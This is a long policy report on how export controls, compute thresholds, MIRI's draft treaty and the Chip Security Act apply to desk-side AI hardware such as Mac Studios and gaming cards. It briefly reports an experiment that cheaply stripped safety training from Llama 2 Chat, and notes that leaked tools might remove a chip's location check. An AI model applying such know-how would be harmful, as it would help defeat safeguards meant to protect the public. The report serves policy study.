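In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) added yield figures in October, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Popa's account of the Reuters report, CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One of the sources said the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

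The 3,000 connections per layer may have been chosen to stay just within a US export-control limit. In January 2025, BIS began to count memory dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias as advanced, which makes it harder for the factories that produce them to buy US equipment.

Huawei says it has its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume as of late November. Chinese buyers also get foreign HBM through unofficial channels. People who spoke to Reuters said it can cost several times the normal price there.

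The Chinese manufacturer CXMT took 10 percent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, GDDR and LPDDR. In 2025 it announced LPDDR5X chips with speeds of up to 10.667 billion transfers per second, faster than the 9.6 billion assumed in the table. A Chinese company building a machine like a Strix Halo mini-PC could therefore buy suitable memory domestically, though it would still need a good processor.

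Huawei already sells a data-center card of this type, the Atlas 300I Duo. It has 96 GB of LPDDR4X, an older generation, and reads 408 GB per second. Four cards could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits per parameter. If each held a quarter of the layers, memory bandwidth would limit one user to 22 tokens per second (408 GB per second ÷ 18.5 GB per token), which is more than fast enough for one reader.

### The memory shortage of 2026

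HBM and LPDDR are made in the same factories, so producing more of one leaves less capacity for the other. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, because the dies are larger and more of them fail. By that estimate, the 288 GB of HBM in one Blackwell Ultra uses capacity that could have produced about 860 GB of ordinary memory, enough for six or seven DGX Sparks. AI servers also use a lot of LPDDR, since Nvidia attaches it to the CPUs in its largest systems.

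As AI companies bought more of both kinds of memory, desk-side machines became more expensive. The DGX Spark now costs 75 percent more than at launch. The price of a Strix Halo mini-PC with 128 GB also rose about 75 percent, from about $2,000 in 2025 to at least $3,500 in November 2026. The price of the 512 GB Mac Studio rose 135 percent, though part of that increase is due to a faster chip.

Memory now accounts for much of the DGX Spark's price. The 128 GB version costs $1,996 more than the 64 GB version, or $31 per extra gigabyte, which is what the whole computer cost per gigabyte at launch.

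The shortage has affected large memory capacities most. Apple charges $25 per gigabyte to upgrade from 96 to 256 GB and $45 per gigabyte to upgrade from 256 to 512 GB, a size it had withdrawn for part of the year. The shortage has restricted ordinary buyers of high-memory computers more than any export or safety rule has. But it restricts them through price, so it hardly affects well-funded buyers, and it will end when factories meet demand.

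The shortage has also affected Chinese AI chips. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, according to Popa.

### How far HBM separates training and mass serving from home use

Chinese chipmakers' willingness to accept expensive or inferior HBM is the best evidence that it matters. They can buy LPDDR from CXMT at home, yet they pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM and are testing a domestic version that costs more and performs worse than the foreign product. They would hardly do this if LPDDR were a good substitute in the chips they want to build.

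HBM is less essential to training than that suggests. Training processes thousands of tokens for each pass over the parameters, so the memory only has to be fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 295 16-bit operations for every byte it reads, and an RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR, about 281. By the same estimate, the M5 Ultra can perform only about 93, so its memory is fast relative to its computing power. Macs can't train large models because they have too little computing power and the links between them are too slow, not because their memory is slow.

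A very powerful chip needs HBM to keep it supplied with data. Without HBM, a developer has to spread the same work over many weaker chips, and how well those chips work together depends on the links between them. The export controls on HBM make it harder for China to build chips powerful enough to avoid this dependence.

HBM's advantage is clearer when a machine serves many people. Suppose 50 people use DeepSeek-V3 on one 512 GB M5 Ultra, each with a context of 32,000 tokens. The parameters and caches take up about 450 GB, so they fit. But to generate one token for each user, the Mac has to read about 80 percent of the experts and all 50 caches, roughly 380 GB. This takes 0.3 seconds, so each person gets about 3 tokens per second, slower than most people read. Eight Blackwell Ultra chips could read the same data in 6 milliseconds.

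Price does little to protect this advantage. A 256 GB M5 Ultra costs about $10,800 and provides around 110 GB per second of bandwidth per $1,000. An H100 provided at most about 155 at its mid-2024 price, and an RTX 5090 provides about 210 even at $8,500. A company with plenty of space and a model that fits on one card could serve the public quite cheaply from GDDR cards.

Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have almost no effect on an individual user. A Mac Studio runs GLM-5.3 without any HBM, and tighter limits wouldn't change that. They could help owners of such machines a little if memory makers that sold less HBM used the spare capacity to make LPDDR.

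The hardest case is a company that serves a large model from racks of LPDDR cards. Qualcomm and Intel evidently expect enough customers to accept lower bandwidth in return for more memory at a lower price. If they are right, a rule that covers only HBM will leave out a growing share of commercial inference. The limit BIS introduced in January 2026 for license reviews would at least count these cards' memory, because it applies to every type of memory.

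## Rules that count training runs or clusters instead of chips

Every rule that sorts chips by score or memory type leaves out some hardware that can do the same job, so legislators and researchers have tried to avoid sorting chips. Some laws count the computation used to train a model, regardless of which chips performed it. A draft treaty counts all the chips at one site together. A bill before the US Congress would require checks on where exported chips are.

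### Training thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also decide to put a model trained with less compute in the class. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

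Most estimates of training computation cover only the last big pre-training run, but the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains.

Three American states set the line ten times higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer count toward the total. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

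The version of New York's RAISE Act that the New York State Senate (2026) published has the same two figures. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The figures also appear in an earlier version of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted Illinois definitions as materially identical to those of the other two states.

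Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and in Illinois they must also pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. A frontier developer with less revenue has fewer duties, but it must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

These laws cover few developers so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

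### How far desk-side owners are from these thresholds

A person with a Mac could not realistically become a frontier developer, although New York and Illinois law allows for it by defining "person" to include individuals. Even an RTX PRO 6000 would need about 1,800 years to reach the EU threshold and about 18,000 years to reach the American one.

Pooling machines doesn't get around the laws either. In New York and Illinois, a "group of persons acting in concert" also counts as one person, so volunteers who trained a large model together over the internet would share the duties of a developer. Covenant-72B, the largest public run of this kind, used only about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of that set by the American one.

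The rules are harder to apply to someone who downloads a model that already exceeds 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, so the original developer's training doesn't count against the home user. The Illinois text is less explicit about whose computing power counts, though Latham & Watkins apparently see no practical difference. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new regulated model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

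### What training thresholds leave out

The state laws affect desk-side users only when a developer releases a model. The laws' definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a company that publishes a frontier model's parameters must publish its report by the time it does so. The laws attach no duties to copies of the model.

The leading open-weight models are probably below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter, its developer would have had to train it on 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Reinforcement learning also counts and could have added a lot, but it would take an enormous amount to make up the difference. Kimi K3 would pass the EU threshold after 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,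 is below both thresholds.

Supporters of training thresholds mostly concede that the thresholds don't govern use. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, describes a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of well-funded developers, and would leave many later harms to rules about how people use AI. He supports measuring training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, reducing it usually makes the model weaker, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. No outside company can make that check when the machine sits under its owner's desk.

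*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that responsible development at the frontier can give others time to prepare defenses. AISI sees the same benefit in the lag of open-weight models.

Better algorithms let more capable models stay under any fixed threshold. Research cited in the same article found that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training computation about every nine months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations two and a half years from now would produce a model as good as a run of 10²⁶ does today. The European Commission can amend its threshold in response. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature seems to have expected this problem, and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,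 may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

### A limit of 16 H100-equivalents

A cluster rule applies to computing capacity before anyone has used it to train a model. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report large clusters as well as large training runs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has proposed much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³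 FLOP of further training.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are, so the treaty would move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility with inspectors. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 Gb/s in total, or if they work on a job together over any network.

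Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 as a compromise. By their estimate, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret cluster just under the limit would be a slow way to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so most hobbyists would stay well under the limit. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They call their numbers guesses and say the limit might have to drop to 8.

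Owners of smaller holdings could keep them at home or at work without registering them, but could not combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to escape monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would also make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 is about 0.42 H100-equivalents by TPP, so this monitoring would cover a sale of three to one customer, but not a sale of two.

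The 10²² threshold is the only one in this group that a desk-side owner could plausibly cross. A workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q cards, running at 35 percent of their rated speed, would reach it in about six months. The owner would need approval for that training run but could leave the workstation unregistered.

### Four Mac Studios in H100-equivalents

The first version of the treaty counted only computing power. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second test that would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, as much as 16 H100s have. The change is aimed at developers who spread a training run over many small sites, each below the computing limit. Because DiLoCo needs the whole model and its optimizer state at every site, 1,280 GB would limit such a run to about 80 billion parameters. MIRI estimates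 that the memory test would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites.

The two tests give wildly different results for desk-side machines. For four Mac Studios with 512 GB each:

- Memory: 4 × 512 ÷ 80 = 25.6 H100s
- Computing power: 4 × 112 ÷ 989 = 0.45 H100s

The second result uses an estimated speed of 112 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each M5 Ultra. Even at twice that speed, the four Macs together would still be slower than one H100.

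A cluster would need 142 Macs to exceed 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. The Macs would cost about $3.2 million with 512 GB of memory each, or $780,000 in the cheapest M5 Ultra version. If each drew 200 watts, as the M3 Ultra does, together they would draw 28 kilowatts, compared with about 11 for the 16 H100 chips alone. Exceeding 1,280 GB of memory would take only three 512 GB Macs, which would cost $67,000 and draw about 600 watts.

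The table repeats the calculation for other machines, using late-2026 prices.

| Machine | H100-equivalents each | Number needed to pass 16 | Cost | Number needed to pass 1,280 GB | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 0.11 | 142 | $3.2 million | 3 | $67,000 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 0.13 | 127 | $890,000 | 11 | $77,000 |
| Strix Halo mini-PC, 128 GB | 0.09 | 188 | $660,000 | 11 | $39,000 |
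| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 0.42 | 38 | $320,000 | 41 | $350,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation, 96 GB | 0.51 | 32 | – | 14 | – |

The treaty limits "accelerator memory" without defining it, so it is unclear whether the memory test applies to these machines. MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If only HBM counts, the test excludes every machine in the table. If unified memory also counts, an office with 81 ordinary laptops of 16 GB each would have a covered cluster, because chips in the same place count together. Scher and colleagues can't have intended that, since they wanted a limit that ordinary people would never cross by accident.

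A better version would apply the memory test only to sites with a minimum amount of computing power. Three Macs would need about 270 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so exempting them would weaken the treaty very little. A minimum of two H100-equivalents would exempt the three Macs and the 11 Sparks but still cover the 14 RTX PRO 6000s, which total about seven H100-equivalents.

### Running and adapting models below the limit

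A limit on computing power hardly affects inference at home. Four Macs can run Kimi K3 with less than 3 percent of the computing power that the treaty would allow without registration. Fine-tuning is also far below the limits. The LoRA job that an RTX PRO 6000 finishes in four hours uses about 1/36,000 of the 10²³ FLOP allowed for further training of an older model.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but write that governments can prevent large modifications. The second claim may be optimistic for small clusters. By their speed estimate, 16 H100s would use up the 10²³ allowance in 73 days, so catching a violation would depend on informants and inspections.

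Scher and colleagues' main answer is that the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control inference too, which they say would take more invasive measures. Delay therefore weakens the proposal, because a treaty can't recall the stronger open-weight models released before it.

Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for restricting AI research. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Four M5 Ultras can perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of training. If the trend continued for just under five years, a year of training on the same four machines could match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves today. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at that point,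 and consider it morally undesirable to try.

Cluster rules also work less well as developers learn to train across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that training across sites makes it easier to split computing power into parts that each stay below a threshold, and harder for governments to find a training run or shut it down.

### Location checks in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling and would not regulate owners' total computing power. According to the summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the US Commerce Department would require a way to verify a chip's location before export, and companies would have to report tampering or diversion.

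The Chip Security Act is close to passing but isn't law yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

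Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Congress may publish the final text within days. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

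The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and "pings". In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it and can't be in Beijing. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because ordinary network delays can cause one, and a machine that is offline doesn't reply.

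The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

The final text's definition of a "covered integrated circuit product" will determine whether gaming and workstation cards are included. If Congress uses export entry 3A090, exported RTX 5090s and RTX PRO 6000s would need a location check, because both score above 4,800. The DGX Spark, Strix Halo machines and the Mac Studio probably would not need one. If Congress limits the definition to chips designed or marketed for data centers, ordinary gaming and workstation cards would be exempt as well.

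Even a broad definition would have little effect on American owners. In the text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025, the duty applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so a card that a shop in Ohio sells to a local customer would not need a location check. The check also does not show what a chip is doing, so the owner of a properly exported card could run or fine-tune any downloaded model.

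Supporters see this narrow purpose as a strength. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Some critics want stronger enforcement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the main requirement.

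If the location check were part of a card's firmware, a workshop that rebuilt the card by moving its chip to a new board might be able to remove the check with leaked tools.

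## The case for and against leaving desk-side machines out of scope

Export rules, training thresholds and draft treaties mostly don't restrict people who own a Mac or a gaming card. Some exempt them deliberately, and others set limits that one person could hardly reach. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Some expect the exemption to reduce safety only slightly. Others think it will remain workable for only a few years, or want the limits lowered over time until they cover small clusters. Critics of hardware controls oppose restricting private computers in any case.

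### Dangerous abilities appear first in large training runs

Sastry and colleagues would exempt small machines because matching an old model is much easier than building the best new one. Better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but large developers benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips. As long as more computation produces better models, a few companies will build the most capable ones, and governments can supervise those companies through the chips they use.

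Heim reasons similarly about training thresholds. He thinks the most important models to cover are those trained with more computation than any before them, because nobody can predict what they will be able to do. Fine-tuning improves a finished model, but he doubts that it can make up for several generations of growth in training computation. If he is right, someone who adapts an older model at home is unlikely to produce a dangerous ability that large developers haven't already seen.

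Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a security processor to AI chips so that countries could check what one another's chips are doing. They would probably exempt consumer gaming cards, provided that governments made the cards harder to use in bulk and kept anyone from stockpiling them. Officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. Governments could also encourage designs like those of game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

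The best argument for leaving desk-side machines out of scope is that people already own so many graphics cards. If even a small amount of computing turned out to be dangerous, a government couldn't practically recall them all, so limits on new cards would hardly slow down a malicious user. The police and intelligence agencies would have to find such people anyway, and the limits would burden ordinary buyers. This argument is weaker for the largest models. Few people own a machine with 512 GB of memory, so a limit on new sales could still slow down malicious users.

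The case for exemption also assumes that a dangerous model stays with its developer. Aarne and Petrie expect hardware protections to keep the parameters of powerful models away from malicious users. But those protections are useless once a developer publishes the parameters, and open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

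Changing a downloaded model can be cheap. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Afterward, the model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Narrow models are another exception, because some need little computation to train. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) estimate that training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP. An RTX PRO 6000 workstation card could perform that much computation in about a week. AlphaFold is a scientific tool, but a program that helped design pathogens might need just as little computation. Sastry and colleagues would leave such models to other policies.

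In some work, the exemption is only a limit on what the researchers studied. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It leaves to further research whether anyone could use them to break a treaty.

### Exclusion only buys time

Pilz, Heim and Brown agree that large developers usually reach new abilities first, but they also ask what happens next. They model the performance that a developer gets for a given amount of money:

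performance = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance that current algorithms get out of those operations. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the leading developers move ahead too.

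Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each keep their own yearly budget fixed. The developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. A few years later the company can afford to train one, and eventually the hobbyist can too. By then the developer has much better models, so it has kept its lead even though the dangerous ability has spread to all three.

Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation available per dollar doubles about every two years and that the computation needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends would cut training costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If language models followed the same trend, in a little over seven years a training run that costs $100 million today would cost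 $10,000, roughly the price of a 256 GB Mac Studio.

A hobbyist might wait that long for training costs to fall enough to train such a model, but doesn't have to wait if one is available to download. Pilz and colleagues describe publishing a model's parameters as immediate and irreversible diffusion, and they want developers to give access only to trusted researchers instead.

They use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. During this period, developers could test their models and tell governments what they found, and defenders could use the best models to find software flaws before attackers do. Governments could also tighten controls on laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Sastry and colleagues similarly want society to use the large, governable clusters to prepare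 defenses, because they expect many risky abilities to become available on hardware that nobody can govern.

A better model doesn't always help the defender, though. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model. Even a much stronger model might not find a cure for it. The developer's lead can also shrink in fields where performance approaches a ceiling. If an ability strongly favors attackers, or if nobody can control the model itself, they think preparation alone would not be enough and governments may have to stop it from spreading.

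The usefulness of the critical period also depends on its length. A few months may be enough to fix widely used software, but is far too short to pass a law on DNA screening or build vaccine factories. The argument for buying time therefore works only if governments start the slower defenses before anyone finds the dangerous ability.

### When ordinary processors seemed to rival AI chips

Better algorithms could, in principle, make AI chips unnecessary, and rules that cover only those chips would then lose most of their effect. This seemed possible when *SLIDE* (2019) reported that an ordinary 44-core server processor had trained a neural network more than 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100, the best graphics chip of the time.

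Many of a network's units contribute almost nothing to any one answer, but a standard program calculates all of them. SLIDE first uses locality-sensitive hashing to sort the units into groups with similar parameters. For each input, it looks up the matching group and calculates and updates only the units in it. Ordinary processors are good at these scattered lookups, while graphics chips are better at multiplying large, regular tables of numbers.

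A follow-up paper, *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021), made the program two to seven times faster than the old version on the same processor. This doesn't mean that the processor was seven times as fast as a graphics chip.

The result was worrying for anyone who wanted to govern AI through its chips, because ordinary processors are everywhere and have a large second-hand market. But there were good reasons to doubt that they would replace graphics chips. The tests used recommendation systems, which suit the method unusually well, and other networks don't always leave so many units idle. The best way to sort the units also depends on the data, and nobody had shown that the method worked on very large systems. Nor were the processors cheaper than the graphics chips. Perhaps the best evidence was that few developers adopted SLIDE, whereas the transformer, the design behind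 today's language models, spread through nearly all of AI in about three years.

The comparison was also uneven, because the processor ran a new algorithm and the graphics chip ran a standard one. It showed that the algorithm saved a lot of work on these tasks, but not that the processor was the better chip.

The doubts proved justified. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia data-center chips, and even the volunteers who train models over the internet use graphics cards or accelerators. The idea of skipping most of the network succeeded as the mixture of experts. Kimi K3, for example, uses less than 4 percent of its parameters for each token. But it skips whole blocks of parameters, so the remaining work is still large multiplications, which suit graphics chips. Personal computers can now run very large models, but mainly because makers gave their graphics chips access to much more memory.

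### Lowering the limits until they reach small clusters

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes the most recent case for stricter limits. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI and co-author of its draft treaty, starts from the premise that some future models will be catastrophically dangerous, including those that could help build a more dangerous successor and those that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm.

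He then argues that governments must prevent the training of such models, because they couldn't contain the models afterward. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model. Developers also keep many copies during training, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted.

Governments would also have to keep lowering any limit on training as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given performance with less computation than before.

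Such a limit could soon cover desk-side machines. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. After four years it would be 0.2, less than half of one RTX 5090. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the limit would have to fall below one RTX 5090 within a year. Barnett acknowledges that limits on computing power would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

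The treaty would also restrict AI research, because limits on chips alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow that progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with legal measures.

Lower training limits also do not cover other ways to get a more capable model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists longer reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation.

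Barnett's proposals would affect small buyers well before the limits fell that far. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to these buyers and promote cloud access instead, because a few large data centers are easier to track than many small owners. He also wants new AI chips to stop working unless their location can be verified.

The MIRI treaty could go further than its exemption for small clusters suggests. Scher and colleagues would have governments track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility. Their definition of AI chips may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, though they leave the details to an annex. Read literally, the treaty would let the owner of an RTX 5090 keep it but not buy its successor. It would also ban the unauthorized resale of parts from discarded AI chips, which could end much of the trade in rebuilt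 cards.

Monitoring gets harder as the limit falls. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors often depend on samples and estimates, which can't easily distinguish a small violation from ordinary error. Interviews and whistleblower programs are also less useful when only a few people are involved. Barnett suggests that internet providers could find training runs spread over many homes by looking for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it. Providers would also have to examine the traffic of people who have done nothing wrong.

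Enforcement would also cost money and erode goodwill. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips through eminent domain, the power to seize private property for public use with compensation. They would let owners of smaller clusters use their chips remotely after the chips are moved to a monitored data center. They consider this a modest burden because companies already rent computing this way, but it would be a much larger one for someone who bought a computer to keep their files at home.

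Heim gives the best reply, arguing that more efficient algorithms don't always justify a lower threshold. A lower threshold keeps pace with what models can do, but it also covers more start-ups and academics and gives regulators more work. If society gets better at defending itself, a given ability becomes less dangerous, so the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Barnett would answer that this depends on defenses nobody can count on. Some losses, including the release of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse, and he thinks governments may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it.

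### Keeping local computing free

Other critics object to controls on personal computers even if those controls would work. Sastry and colleagues cite two of them, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who warned in 2023 about threats to privacy and the concentration of power. In 2025 Montana turned a similar view into law. Its Right to Compute Act lets the state restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing only when this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. (A state law can't override federal export controls, however.)

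Privacy is the most direct reason to leave desk-side machines out of scope. Their users can ask a model a medical or legal question without sending it to a company. If governments steered small users to the cloud, as Barnett proposes, those questions would pass through someone else's data center.

Local machines also protect their owners from being cut off by a cloud provider. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon's cloud service stopped hosting the social network Parler. Pilz and colleagues mention this as a precedent for cloud companies restricting harmful services, but someone who distrusts large companies can see it as a reason to own the hardware.

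Leaving desk-side machines out of scope helps researchers, who can examine and change an open-weight model in ways that a cloud service may not allow. It also helps competition, because large companies might use hardware rules to keep out smaller rivals, as Sastry and colleagues warn. They also warn that remote shutdown switches could give attackers a new target, and argue that digital technology has contributed so much to economic growth partly because most people can use computers without asking permission. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups, whose interests are broader, to try a wider range of uses than companies do.

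This independence has limits. Desk-side users still depend on a few companies for their machines, and on a few well-funded developers for new models.

The best answer to this position is that private ownership doesn't justify every risk to other people. Sastry and colleagues think preventive controls can make sense when a harm would be so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterward. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would meet that test, and preventing a pandemic would presumably also count as a compelling interest under Montana's law. Supporters of local computing can reply that nobody has shown the models people run at home are that dangerous, and that a cloud company with millions of users can also do great harm.

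### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. If algorithmic progress is close to 3-fold a year, a limit on small clusters might stay useful for several years, but at 60-fold it would be obsolete within months. Tests could show how much damage a few copies of a model can do, especially if the tests covered defended networks and biological risks. Governments could test enforcement by hiding a few small clusters and seeing how many their inspectors find.

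Whether defenders can keep up is also a factual question, but the answer probably differs by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to test and produce. Someone who thinks mainly about hacking may therefore accept open-weight models that someone who thinks mainly about pandemics would restrict.

People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about policy, because tests of AI models can't show how much weight each danger deserves. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and would give up a lot of privacy and economic growth to reduce it. Someone else might accept their estimate but refuse to let governments monitor private computers, perhaps because they fear a future government would abuse the power.

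People also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear, since they couldn't undo the release of a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues would keep controls narrow and review them at least once a year. Both approaches could justify stopping a company from training a model that might kill millions of people, but they could lead to different decisions about a 512 GB Mac, which has no such model to run today but might in a few years.
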